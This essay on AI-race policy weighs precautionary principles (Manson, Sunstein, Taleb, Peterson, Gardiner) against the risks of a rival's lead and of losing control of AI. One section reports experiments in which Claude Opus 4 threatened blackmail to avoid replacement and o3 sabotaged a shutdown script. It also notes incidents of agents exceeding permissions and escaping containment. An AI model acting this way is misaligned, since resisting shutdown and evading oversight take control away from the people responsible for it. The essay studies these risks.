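Tan's remedies change the payoffs. If the states agreed to share the prize, the follower would have less to fear. In the example, promising the follower a share of about 44% would prevent deployment until the expected benefits to both states combined outweighed the expected harm. But a winner with decisive military superiority could break the agreement, so the state that most needed to rely on the promise might not believe it. Tan also suggests requiring a state or company to put down a deposit, which it would forfeit if it deployed AGI without a safety certificate.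 The deposit would have to be 2*D* to match the full harm to both states. Tan admits nobody could pay that much, but a smaller deposit would still discourage some unsafe deployment.

Verification could help while each side can see that the other is far from AGI. Near the end of the race, it might set off a rush to deploy, because a state that learns it is about to lose may deploy an unsafe system first. This is a serious problem for any agreement that relies on inspection alone. It applies less directly to a temporary cap on research, since Tan's model covers a single, irreversible decision to deploy, whereas a state that caps research for a few months can lift the cap if its rival gets too close.

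### How far behind China is

China's main disadvantage is computing power. Chhabra (2025) testified to the US Senate that China was investing heavily in energy, talent and computing power, and that it meaningfully lagged only in computing power, because it could not make enough AI chips at home. Anthropic also describes the democracies' lead in computing power as substantial and credits it partly to export controls. The company competes with Chinese developers, so it has an interest in keeping those controls.

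If computing power alone determined how capable models are, Chinese models would probably be further behind than Amodei's estimate of 6 to 12 months. One explanation for the narrower gap is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Chhabra testified that both large and small Chinese laboratories were using it. It is uncertain how much of their progress depends on it.

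### Whether restraint also slows followers

Distillation supports the case for restriction because a follower that depends on the leader's models will slow down when the leader does. Suppose two-thirds of a follower's progress comes from copying and one-third from its own research. If the leader stops improving its models, the follower can continue at full speed only until it has learned what it can from the existing ones. After that it advances at a third of its former speed. To overtake the leader, it has to make discoveries that the leader has not made, using fewer chips.

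*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) reports that the AI Futures Project puts the leading country four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, but thinks the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped advancing. These estimates imply that the rival would advance at between a third and two-thirds of the leader's former pace. Having less of the leader's work to copy could explain part of the difference, and a shortage of chips could explain much of the rest.

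The effect on followers also depends on what the restriction covers. A cap on research leaves them with fewer new models and methods to copy. A ban on releasing new models to the public makes distillation harder, but the developer can continue its research in private and may extend its lead. If a rule stops research but lets companies keep selling existing models, followers have time to catch up with those models but get little help going further.

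Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, notes that someone could steal a company's new algorithms even if it never built or deployed a dangerous model with them. Anthropic said it would use its six-week delay partly to protect its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Better security makes a slowdown less risky because it prevents a rival from using the pause to steal what it cannot build. It is also one of the few measures that people worried about China and people worried about loss of control both have reason to support.

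### How long a pause could fit within a lead

Gan, an economist, asked whether a leader could make AI much safer before a rival caught up. Gan's model follows one AI laboratory from the point when AI fully automates software engineering to the point when it outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The laboratory divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. It must keep the monthly risk of catastrophe, here meaning an irreversible loss of control, within a set limit. It must also reach each stage of progress no more than 12 months later than it would have at full speed. This deadline stands in for the rival, which the model otherwise leaves out.

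Most of the numbers come from an example by the AI Futures Project. In that example, the whole period lasts 18 months at full speed and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Other forecasts of the risk are much lower. Gan cites one group that gives a 25% chance of takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates for the danger range from 5% to 10%. A lower starting risk does not change the results on timing if the limit on monthly risk is lowered to match.

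The limit is about 1.6% a month for each of three leading companies. Without any safety research, the risk from merely running the final model would be about 57 times the combined limit, so researchers would have to halve it nearly six times. Under Gan's assumptions, that reduction would take at least 17.2 months if all computing power went to safety research. The laboratory has 30 months, the original 18 plus the 12 that the deadline allows. It can therefore keep both promises only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as Gan assumes, since 17.2 is 57% of 30. If the rival needed only six months to catch up, the minimum would be 72%.

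Those are minimum figures, because a laboratory also needs computing power to build the models. Gan describes a schedule that allows for this, in which the laboratory spends the first 12 months entirely on safety research, then follows its original development path a year late. Because its computing power doubles every six months, it has four times as much after the pause. Capability research that would have taken half of its computing power now takes an eighth, and the rest can go to safety.

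This schedule works if safety research is at least 69% as productive as Gan assumes. At that level, the chance of catastrophe falls to 8%, but customers get no service for 30 months and lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. Few companies would accept this voluntarily, and a government that imposed it would cut hospitals, businesses and its own agencies off from the laboratory's models.

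The model's greatest weakness is that nobody has measured how productive safety research is. Gan estimated it from the AI Futures Project's judgement that strict safety rules could cut the risk from 75% to about 40%, treating those rules as equivalent to a year's pause. The model shows what follows if that judgement is roughly right, but it cannot confirm that a year of research would help. The schedule also assumes that lessons from early AI models still apply to later ones. If half of this knowledge became useless, safety research would have to be more productive than Gan assumes.

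An early pause is usually best in the model. A 12-month pause at the start, with computing power moved from capability research to safety research, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. If safety research became three times as productive by the end of the period and half of the early knowledge were lost, it would be best to start the pause after about nine months, but that delay would lower the chance of catastrophe only from 30% to 27%. Once dangerous models are running, further waiting can increase the total risk, because those models may cause a catastrophe during the pause.

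Leaving out the rival makes the results look better than they may be in practice. A Chinese company could catch up during the pause without doing the same safety research, and its models could then cause a loss of control, a risk that Gan's 8% does not include. China might also speed up on seeing the United States stop, or slow down because it had less to copy, and either response would change the deadline.

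Amodei thinks that the right choices can make AI's risks "very small". Lifland replies that making them that small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, and so would probably need an international agreement. Gan's results are compatible with Lifland's view, since an 8% chance of catastrophe is much lower than 75% but still far from very small. If safety research is productive, a lead of about a year may be enough for a useful pause but not enough to make AI safe.

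### How bad a rival's lead would be

Being overtaken is not a disaster in itself. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but objects that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks which capabilities China would lead in, by how much and for how long. A slightly better model does not obviously give a country military dominance, which also depends on factories, energy, alliances and supply lines. Others, including Leavy (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, see any slowdown as a strategic mistake.

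AI acceleration is the best reason to fear even a short lead. At an ordinary pace, a country six months behind has six months of progress to make up. If research ran five times as fast, that country would have two and a half years of ordinary progress to make up. The leader might then be able to disable its rival's weapons or computer systems before the rival could respond. Tan assumes something close to this by giving the follower almost none of the prize.

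The same acceleration would make AI harder to control. Bauschard asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to override every other source of national strength. The question applies equally to China. A Chinese government that lost control of its systems would not dominate anyone for long, and the resulting catastrophe would threaten both countries. For China to gain lasting dominance, its AI would have to be powerful enough to defeat the United States and still obey the Chinese government.

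A higher estimate of the risk of losing control therefore limits how likely lasting dominance by a rival can be. Someone who thinks that unrestricted automation has a 30% chance of ending in loss of control can give such dominance at most a 70% chance, even if restriction makes it certain that the rival will overtake. People who expect AI to be powerful but easy to control have the most reason to worry about a rival's lead.

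The harm also depends greatly on whether the rival's lead is temporary or permanent. A country can recover from losing a few years of exports or having to accept an unfavourable treaty, but it may never recover if its rival can prevent any future challenge.

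## Catastrophic versions of the principle

Some defenders of precaution try to answer Sunstein's objection by limiting the principle to catastrophes. Almost any activity could harm someone, but few could end civilisation, so the limited principle should seldom forbid both an activity and the precaution against it. Five versions of this idea differ over what counts as a catastrophe, and even more over how much evidence of a threat is needed to apply the principle.

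### Manson's catastrophe principle

In the 2002 paper that divided precautionary principles into three parts, Manson described a "catastrophe principle". As Turner and Hartzell explain it, its harm condition is a catastrophic effect, and its evidence condition is bare possibility, meaning that nothing anyone knows rules the effect out. Under this principle, a state would have to halt AI research automation as soon as someone described a route to disaster that nobody could rule out.

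Manson compared this reasoning to Pascal's wager. Blaise Pascal, a seventeenth-century French mathematician, argued that people should believe in God even without proof. If God exists, believers gain eternal happiness and unbelievers risk eternal suffering, and if God does not exist, believers lose little. The "many gods" objection is that other gods are possible too, including one who might punish people who believe only to protect themselves and reward those who follow the evidence. Belief could then be as dangerous as unbelief, so the wager gives no reason to choose it.

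The same objection works against precautions. Suppose a state bans fossil fuels because warming might cause human extinction. An opponent can answer that the ban might cause an economic collapse, which might lead to a nuclear war and a nuclear winter that kills everyone. Similarly, a halt to AI research might leave humanity without the only technology that could have deflected an asteroid. Neither scenario has to be likely, because the principle applies to any catastrophe that is possible.

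The many-gods objection is decisive against the catastrophe principle but much weaker against versions that require stronger evidence of a threat. Defenders of Pascal can argue that some gods are more credible than others, and a state can likewise compare threats. Loss of control has research and recorded incidents behind it, while the asteroid was made up for the argument. Adding a rule that the precaution must not itself threaten catastrophe does not help, since every precaution fails that test if bare possibility counts.

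### Sunstein's Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle

Sunstein, who rejected the strong version, proposed a principle against catastrophe in 2005 and developed it in 2006 as the Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle. It calls for special measures against catastrophic worst cases, even when regulators cannot reliably estimate how likely they are.

Sunstein based the principle on three ideas. First, people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of an enormous loss. A one-in-a-thousand chance of 100 million deaths equals 100,000 expected deaths, but officials may dismiss it as remote. Second, politicians tend to delay precautions that cost money now and bring benefits much later. Third, under uncertainty it may be reasonable to give the worst case extra weight, in some cases by using maximin.

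Only one of these foundations, the point about uncertainty, calls for a method other than cost-benefit analysis. The point about expected value is a reason to do cost-benefit analysis properly, and someone who rejects precautionary principles altogether could accept it. The argument about delay fits climate change, Sunstein's main example, better than it fits AI. Amodei's fear of a hijacked internet concerned the next six to twelve months, within a politician's term of office. Politicians have another reason to put off restricting AI, because one country would bear the burden while every country shared the protection.

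Sunstein also tells regulators to consider what a precaution would cost and whether it would create catastrophic risks of its own. This protects the principle from the many-gods objection, but it leaves much to judgement. Two officials could accept the principle and still disagree about a cap on AI research because they differ on how dangerous a rival's lead would be.

### Hartzell-Nichols's eight conditions

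Lauren Hartzell-Nichols, who co-wrote the vagueness objection to the Wingspread statement as Lauren Hartzell, later defended a catastrophic version. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hartzell-Nichols proposed replacing "the" precautionary principle with separate principles for particular kinds of threat. The one for catastrophes has eight conditions, which define a catastrophe, specify what people must know before precaution is required, and set criteria for appropriate measures. Hartzell-Nichols defines catastrophes as outcomes in which millions of people could suffer severely.

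The principle comes with a decision-making framework, in which officials draw on all available information, assess how likely the harm is under different scenarios, list every available precaution and how well it would work, and name who is responsible for carrying it out. This answers some of Turner and Hartzell's complaints about Wingspread. For AI, the scenarios would have to include rivals that match restraint and rivals that race, and the precautions would include imposing restrictions only if rivals verifiably do the same.

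The number of people affected is a clearer test than "serious harm", but harms other than loss of control can also meet it. Cancer kills nearly 10 million people a year. If faster AI research would lead to an effective treatment for most cancers, a halt that delayed the treatment by a year could leave millions of people to suffer severely. The delay would then count as a catastrophe, although society would recover from it. Supporters of a halt could answer that the treatment is speculative, but they would have to apply the same standard to loss of control.

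### Taleb's argument from ruin

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, propose a strong version with a higher threshold for harm. They reserve the principle for "ruin", meaning irreversible damage that spreads through a whole system, such as human extinction. A gambler who loses everything is ruined in this sense, because he has nothing left to bet. Under their version, an action suspected of risking ruin should not go ahead unless its proponents can show with near-certainty that it is safe.

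Taleb and colleagues argue that small risks of ruin add up when they are repeated. A society that accepts a one-in-ten-thousand chance of ruin because it is small has the same reason to accept it again. After 7,000 such gambles the chance of ruin has passed 50%, and after 50,000 it is above 99%. Their other argument is that permanent destruction is an infinite harm, because they measure harm by how much is destroyed and for how long. Even a tiny probability of it therefore outweighs any finite benefit.

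The argument from repetition depends on the danger staying roughly constant. If each new generation of AI models carries a 1% chance of loss of control, the total chance passes 50% at the sixty-ninth generation. But if the danger starts at 1% and halves with each generation, the total never reaches 2%. The argument's strength for AI therefore depends on whether safety methods improve faster than models become dangerous. AI acceleration makes the argument more worrying because it brings the generations closer together and may leave less time between them to improve those methods.

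The argument from infinite harm cannot distinguish a large risk of ruin from a tiny one, because a 90% chance and a one-in-a-billion chance both have infinite expected harm. It therefore gives no guidance to a state whose every option leaves some chance of loss of control. Taleb and colleagues limit the problem by treating some risks as practically zero, such as the risk that scratching one's nose will end life, because the Earth has survived trillions of natural variations over three billion years. There is no comparable record for advanced AI, or for a world in which states try to restrict it.

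Taleb and colleagues apply the principle to genetically modified crops, which can spread and crossbreed with wild plants, but not to small amounts of nuclear power, because they think a reactor accident would do mostly local damage. The crop example is disputed. In 2016 the US National Academies of Sciences reviewed the research and found no good evidence that genetically modified foods on sale were riskier to health than conventional ones. Taleb and colleagues had already rejected this kind of reassurance, arguing that surviving one round of Russian roulette does not make the next round safe. They are right about rare disasters, but whether the principle applies then depends almost entirely on whether a technology is classified as able to spread. AI agents look more like crops than reactors on this test, because software can copy itself across connected computers within seconds.

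Taleb and colleagues distinguish danger to one person from danger to everyone, in reply to the objection that the precautionary principle leads to paralysis. Crossing the road can kill a pedestrian, but people look first, and one pedestrian's death does not cause others. Progress can continue through small trials whose failures stay local. For AI, this favours research in isolated computing clusters over research on systems connected to the internet, provided the isolation holds.

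They also warn against precautions that add a new intervention to a complex system, because its side effects may create the danger it was meant to prevent. They prefer removing the dangerous activity or putting up barriers that stop damage from spreading. A halt fits this advice well because it removes an activity, but building advanced AI first to defend against a rival's AI does not fit it. The advice is harder to follow when a rival continues its research, since a state cannot stop that research without sanctions, sabotage or threats, all of which are new interventions.

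### Peterson's deletion rule

In 2003 the philosopher Martin Peterson formulated a rule for eliminating options before choosing among them. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the rule eliminates any option that has a non-zero probability of an outcome "below some constant c". It gives no method for choosing among the options that remain.

In the example table, no options remain, because every option scores 0 in the last column, where automation is dangerous and rivals race. Choosing a different threshold cannot fix this, because any *c* above 0 removes all three rows, and a *c* of 0 or less removes none, since no outcome is below 0. The state can avoid this problem only if it is certain that the last column is impossible.

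A natural repair is to delete an option only if its chance of catastrophe exceeds some limit. Let *p* be the probability that automation is dangerous and *q* the probability that rivals race, and suppose the two are independent. Continuing leads to loss of control with probability *p*. Either form of restriction leads to it with probability *p* × *q*, because automation has to be dangerous and rivals have to race. If *p* is 20% and *q* is 25%, the chance of losing control is 20% for continuing and 5% for restricting. A limit of 10% would delete only continuing, but a limit of 4% would delete every option again.

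The repair also lets people trade a small chance of catastrophe for ordinary benefits, which Peterson's original rule forbids. In *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, Stefánsson (2018) proved impossibility results for two plausible formulations of the principle, which illustrate how hard it is to combine precaution with any such trade. The argument from ruin suggests that this is hard partly because every project might stay under the limit while thousands together made disaster likely. A state could limit the combined risk from all projects, but it would then have to decide which ones may use up the allowance.

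### When a rival's dominance or a war counts as a catastrophe

The five versions fill the three parts of a precautionary principle as follows.

| Version | Harm condition | Evidence condition | Precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manson's catastrophe principle | Any catastrophic effect | Bare possibility | Whatever would prevent the effect |
| Sunstein's principle | A catastrophic worst case | No reliable probability needed | Special measures, after considering their costs and dangers |
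| Hartzell-Nichols's principle | Millions could suffer severely | A realistic threat | Measures that meet set criteria |
| Taleb and colleagues' principle | Irreversible ruin of a whole system | Suspicion of ruin, without near-certainty of safety | Do not go ahead |
| Peterson's rule | An outcome below a fixed level | Any non-zero probability | Delete the option |

Dominance by a rival counts under Manson's catastrophe principle, since it might be catastrophic. Under Hartzell-Nichols's definition, it counts if the rival would starve or imprison millions, but not if the rival would only impose harsh trade terms. Sunstein's principle requires a similar judgement about the size of the loss. Dominance has a value of 20 in the table, so it counts under Peterson's rule if the threshold is above 20.

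It is less clear whether Taleb and colleagues would count a rival's dominance as ruin. Their examples of ruin are extinctions, which suggests that dominance does not count, because people and institutions would survive it. But they also measure harm by how long the destruction lasts, and a permanent tyranny would do infinite harm by that measure. Someone who expects a rival's dominance to be permanent can therefore use their mathematics to argue for racing, even though Taleb and colleagues would probably regard racing as a dangerous intervention.

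Whether dominance counts as a catastrophe matters most for restricting alone. If only loss of control counts, restricting alone has a *p* × *q* chance of catastrophe, the same as the conditional option. If dominance counts too, restricting alone ends in catastrophe whenever rivals race, because the race leads to dominance if automation is safe and to loss of control if it is dangerous. The chance of catastrophe is then *q*, so restricting alone is safer than continuing only if rivals are less likely to race than automation is to be dangerous.

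Suppose *p* is 20%. If *q* is 50%, the chance of catastrophe is 20% for continuing, 50% for restricting alone and 10% for restricting conditionally. If *q* is 10%, the chances are 20%, 10% and 2%. The conditional option does best in both cases because the table assumes perfect verification. This comparison also assumes that dominance and loss of control are equally bad. Someone who thinks people could eventually overthrow a dominant rival would reject that assumption.

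War is missing from the table, but it could result from either restricting alone or racing ahead. A state that restricted alone might bomb its rival's data centres if the rival was about to win, and a rival might do the same to a state that raced ahead. A war in which millions suffered would be a catastrophe under Hartzell-Nichols's definition, whoever won, and Sunstein's principle would probably cover it too. Taleb and colleagues' version would cover it only if it threatened civilisation as a whole, as a large nuclear war might. The danger of war is a stronger objection to restricting alone if the government would fight to avoid being second than if it would accept a rival's lead.

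### Clarke's dilemma for research bans

In 2005 Clarke examined proposals to halt or restrict research in AI, nanotechnology and genetic engineering because of possible catastrophes. Drawing on Sunstein and Manson, Clarke argued that versions of the precautionary principle strong enough to justify significant restrictions also recommend contradictory policies, while weaker versions avoid the contradiction but cannot justify the restrictions.

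The dilemma holds for Manson's catastrophe principle and Peterson's rule, which rule out the precaution along with the research. It is less convincing against Sunstein's catastrophic principle, which lets officials compare the dangers on each side and may still support a strict cap if loss of control is the more credible danger. Clarke could reply that the cap would then be justified by the comparison, which a state could make without any precautionary principle. That is partly true, but the principle would still stop officials from leaving out the worst case just because nobody can quantify it.

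### A legal duty to regulate AI

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that international law already requires states, rather than just allowing them, to reduce the risk that AI will cause human extinction. Scientists disagree about the probability of extinction, but Druzin and colleagues say scientists generally accept that it is above zero. They cite a 2022 survey in which more than a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. They think existing rules deal with narrower matters such as privacy and consumer safety.

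They argue that the precautionary principle is a general principle of international law that now covers threats to human existence, so states cannot use scientific uncertainty to excuse inaction. They also argue that human rights law gives the principle force, because the right to life requires states to protect people from threats as well as to refrain from killing them.

Lawyers disagree about the first part. In 1998 the World Trade Organization's appeal body declined to decide whether the precautionary principle had become binding on all states, and in 2011 an international tribunal's seabed chamber found only a trend toward this. The second part has stronger legal support, since the United Nations Human Rights Committee stated in 2018 that the duty to protect life extends to reasonably foreseeable threats. But "reasonably foreseeable" is a higher standard than "above zero", so the duty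 depends on how good the evidence is.

Druzin and colleagues first set out the duty without an exception for precautions that create dangers of their own. They mention Chinese models from DeepSeek and Alibaba as evidence that competition has made the danger more urgent, not as a reason why one country's restriction might backfire. Separate parts of the article cover cost-benefit analysis and international cooperation. Obliging all states to cooperate would avoid much of the problem, because a state would be restricting AI together with its rivals.

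If a state had to act alone, the right to life would count both for and against halting automation. The same duty that requires protection from AI also requires protection from foreign attack, and it arguably covers patients who would die waiting for a medicine. A duty to "mitigate" the threat does not establish which of these people a government should put first. It rules out doing nothing, but a government could meet it with a reporting rule, outside evaluation or serious negotiations. It does not by itself require a state to halt automation while its rivals continue.

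### How credible a threat must be

Nearly all philosophers who defend precaution agree that some threats are too fanciful to count. Many also think that the required evidence should fall as the possible harm grows. Without a lower limit, a sufficiently terrible story would need no evidence at all. A more sensible rule therefore lowers the standard for worse harms, but never below a minimum that every threat must meet. Fears that 5G phone masts will cause mass illness don't meet this minimum, however many people the masts could affect, because they have no credible scientific basis.

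The minimum can be set without estimating a probability. Henry Shue, a philosopher who writes about climate change, proposed in 2010 that a threat of massive loss is likely enough to act on if people understand well how it would happen and the conditions for it are accumulating. Other signs of credibility include independent lines of evidence, agreement among experts and comparable past events. A threat from a new technology can meet Shue's test before the technology has caused serious harm, but only if the threat has a plausible mechanism.

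In 2015, Carter and Peterson pointed out a problem with using probabilities. Suppose a forecasting model gives a 10% chance of loss of control, and experts are 50% confident in the model. Multiplying the figures gives 5%. If their confidence were 10%, the result would be 1%, which might fall below the minimum probability that calls for precaution. Lower confidence in the model would then mean less precaution, although uncertainty is usually given as a reason for more.

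One reply is that weaker evidence for a particular outcome makes that outcome less credible. But multiplying a model's estimate by the probability that the model is right assumes that there is no danger if it is wrong. Suppose a model puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% and has a 50% chance of being right. If the chance of catastrophe is 20% when the model is wrong, the overall estimate is half of 10% plus half of 20%, or 15%. Doubts about a forecast can therefore raise the estimate as well as lower it, and a minister who rejects a model still has to estimate the danger without it.

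### Whether loss of control is a credible threat

In 2025 most of the evidence came from experiments. That June, Anthropic placed 16 models from several developers in simulated companies. In one scenario, the model had access to emails showing that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. In 96% of trials, Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair. Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave the model few other ways to avoid replacement, and had seen no such behaviour in real use. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, found that OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown script in seven of 100 trials even when told to allow the shutdown. These experiments showed that models could act against the people in charge of them, but did not show that people would be unable to stop them.

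Incidents also occurred outside such experiments in 2026, including the Hugging Face attack and the escapes from containment that Bengio described to the UN Security Council. Shue's test is whether people understand the mechanism, and they understand several parts of it. Agents can pursue aims that nobody gave them, exceed their permissions, hide what they are doing and work together. The missing part is permanence, because people noticed these incidents and were able to respond, and nobody has shown that agents could survive a determined effort by companies and governments to shut them down. METR's finding that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe also counts against an immediate danger.

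The conditions for a catastrophe are becoming more evident as companies run more agents, give them longer tasks and rely on them for more of the research that produces the next models. The evidence linking catastrophe to AI acceleration is less direct than the evidence of misbehaviour, because the link depends on control methods falling behind as research speeds up. Epoch AI's finding that models could not match a human research project suggests that there may be more time than the fastest forecasts allow, but METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that acceleration has begun.

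This is enough to make loss of control through AI acceleration a credible threat, but not to give it a precise probability. It meets the evidence conditions of Manson's catastrophe principle and Peterson's rule, which almost any evidence would satisfy. It also meets Sunstein's condition, which does not require a reliable probability, and probably Hartzell-Nichols's. For Taleb and colleagues, a credible route to irreversible harm across connected systems is enough, because no developer can offer near-certainty of safety.

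A state has to apply the same standard of evidence to a rival's lasting dominance as to loss of control over AI. A rival might plausibly catch up during a long pause, but that would not show that its dominance would last. Nobody has seen a country use AI to make itself impossible to challenge, just as nobody has seen AI agents that people could not shut down. A government that demands proof of permanence would dismiss both threats, while one that accepts a plausible route to permanence would probably have to take both seriously.

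## Gardiner's Rawlsian core precautionary principle

Loss of control and a rival's lasting dominance are both credible threats, but nobody can give either a precise probability. A state weighing one against the other needs a decision rule that works without probabilities. One such rule is maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It works poorly as a general rule, and Gardiner (2006), in *A core precautionary principle*, proposed limiting it to situations where it makes sense.

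### Why maximin fails as a general rule

Maximin selects the option whose worst outcome is best and ignores all other outcomes. It requires only a ranking of outcomes from worst to best. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the problem with maximin using two options. The first yields 7 in one scenario and 6 in the other, while the second yields 15 and 5. Maximin selects the first because 6 is higher than 5, and so gives up a possible 15 to avoid losing one point. If the first scenario had a probability of 99%, the second option would have an expected value of 14.9, against 6.99 for the first. The cautious choice would be sensible only if something important depended on the difference between 5 and 6, such as having enough food to survive.

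Clarke quotes a more everyday example, published by the economist John Harsanyi in 1975. Someone in New York can choose between a dull, badly paid job there and an interesting, well-paid one in Chicago, but taking the Chicago job means catching a plane. The plane might crash, so maximin recommends the dull job. Neither Rawls nor Gardiner disputes that this is bad advice.

Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, called the rule "a terrible idea" for regulation in general, because it is likely to make people worse off. Sunstein nevertheless found it attractive in four situations:

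1. The worst cases are very bad and not improbable.
2. The worst cases are highly improbable, but so bad that preventing them may be worth the cost anyway.
3. Nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes.
4. The probabilities have a "fat tail", meaning that very bad outcomes are more likely than usual.

In the first two situations, ordinary cost-benefit analysis may already recommend preventing the worst case, so maximin adds little. Maximin has a more independent role in the other two. Even there, Sunstein warns, preventing the worst case may be very expensive or may rule out "miracles", extraordinary benefits with a low or unknown probability. Many people expect both miracles and catastrophes from AI, so the warning applies directly to AI.

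### Rawls's three conditions and Gardiner's fourth

Rawls used maximin in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) to work out which principles of justice people would choose if they did not know what place in society they would have. Rawls did not recommend it for decisions in general. As Sunstein explained in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024), Rawls thought the rule plausible where three conditions hold:

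1. People cannot assign probabilities to the outcomes, or have good reason to distrust any estimates.
2. They care very little about what they might gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects have outcomes that people can hardly accept.

The case for maximin is strongest when all three conditions hold completely.

Gardiner illustrates the idea with a choice between two options. A either pays $100 or gets the chooser shot, while B either pays $50 or brings a slap on the wrist. Maximin selects B, and most people would agree, because the extra $50 is not worth the risk of being shot. But the answer depends on the conditions. Sunstein points out that A might be the better choice if it were almost certain to pay $100 and B were almost certain to bring the slap. The second condition matters just as much, because the extra $50 would no longer be a small gain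 if the chooser needed exactly $100 for a life-saving operation.

Gardiner added a fourth condition to Rawls's three, requiring that the outcomes be realistic so that only credible threats count. The Rawlsian core principle is to use maximin, but only when all four conditions hold. Gardiner's everyday example is buying insurance, and the main policy example is climate change. The climate system is too complex for reliable probabilities, unchecked warming may be catastrophic, and the world economy can manage the cost of stabilising emissions. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gardiner thinks disputes about climate precautions are really about whether the conditions hold, for instance about which outcomes are unacceptable.

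Clarke thinks the strong version forbids every option, but accepts that the Rawlsian core principle avoids this problem. The core principle compares whole policies by their worst outcomes, and there is nearly always a policy whose worst outcome is at least as good as the others'. It can therefore recommend a policy even if every option is dangerous. Whether it should guide a state's decision about automating AI research depends on the four conditions.

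### Forecasts of catastrophe in 2026

The first condition can hold even though experts have produced plenty of numbers, since people may have good reason to distrust them. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly surveys AI experts, the public and "superforecasters", who have outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. In May and June 2026 it asked about a catastrophe in which AI causes the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the median expert's answers:

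| Catastrophe by | If AI progress to 2030 is slow | If AI progress to 2030 is rapid |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Forecasters on both sides agreed that faster progress raises the danger by leaving society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would come first and prompt governments to act.

Medians conceal how far apart individual forecasters are. In a 2022 tournament on existential risk, experts and superforecasters estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. According to a reader's comment on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, the 5th percentile of their answers was about one in a million and the 95th was 37%. Results also differ greatly between surveys. In MIT's more recent *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 types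 of AI risk each had at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. A broader definition of catastrophe could explain much of the gap, but a minister would still struggle to combine the two into one estimate.

Individual forecasters are also very unsure of their own answers. According to the same reader's comment, the January 2026 range that Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gave for the arrival of superintelligence ran from 2027 to 2195, and Lifland's ran from 2028 to 2165. Each range left a 10% chance outside it at each end. The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported slightly shorter timelines and somewhat more confidence in them. Even so, agreement among forecasters would remove only part of the problem when each of them is this unsure.

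Events can overtake such forecasts within weeks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May. Experts predicted how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. Their median forecast was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey began. On 8 May, METR credited a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model with 3 hours and 6 minutes. Assuming that AI will outperform leading professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at some point this century, the same experts' median date for this was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

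### Whether that counts as uncertainty

Some economists deny that people ever lack probabilities. Milton Friedman held that analysts may treat people as if they assigned a number to every conceivable event, since their choices reveal how likely they think things are. Sunstein replies that the choices of two Labrador retrievers also reveal such judgements, but this does not mean that the dogs never face real uncertainty. Being able to get a number from someone is no reason to act on it. Sunstein doubts that anyone has a basis for saying whether the chance that AI will do horrific harm within 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%.

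Another common objection is that maximin assumes infinite risk aversion, because someone who follows it would refuse any gain to avoid the tiniest chance of disaster. Sunstein rejects this objection because it relies on probabilities, which are supposed to be unknown in the cases where maximin applies. Someone who has no idea whether the danger is 0.0001% or 60% may quite reasonably refuse a chance of great wealth, even though refusing it over a known 0.0001% danger would be absurd.

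Sunstein gives more weight to the objection that pure uncertainty is rare. Regulators can often put limits on a probability, for example between 1% and 5%, and such "bounded uncertainty" may be enough for a decision. Suppose a use of AI costs society $500 million and brings benefits of between $600 million and $500 billion. A ban would be a mistake wherever the true figure lies, even if nobody can assign probabilities within that range. When the limits on a probability are narrow and low, the complaint about excessive caution also regains its force.

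In the example table, if rivals match restraint, continuing has the higher expected value whenever the probability of danger is below 30%. The panel's medians for 2100, 2% and 10%, are well below 30%. A state that treated them as reliable limits on the probability of danger would not need maximin and, on the table's values, would continue. The tournament's 37% is above the threshold, so a state that took the whole range of estimates seriously would get no clear answer from expected value. The surveys also measured something different from loss of control. People could permanently lose the ability to correct AI systems without a tenth of them dying, and AI could kill that many people through a war or a pandemic while its developers remained in control.

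The first condition therefore mostly holds for AI acceleration. People know enough to rule out both near-certain safety and near-certain disaster, but their remaining estimates fall on both sides of the point where the decision changes. Sunstein accepts that such cases are exotic, but adds that "we are living with some of them".

### Whether people care little about the gains

The second condition is much harder to meet. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* describes forecasts of more than a million fewer deaths from diseases that people cannot currently eradicate, and a ten-year rise in life expectancy. Almost everyone cares a good deal about an extra decade of life. Sunstein likewise says that removing the worst cases associated with AI would also mean losing "extraordinary gains" in money, health and safety.

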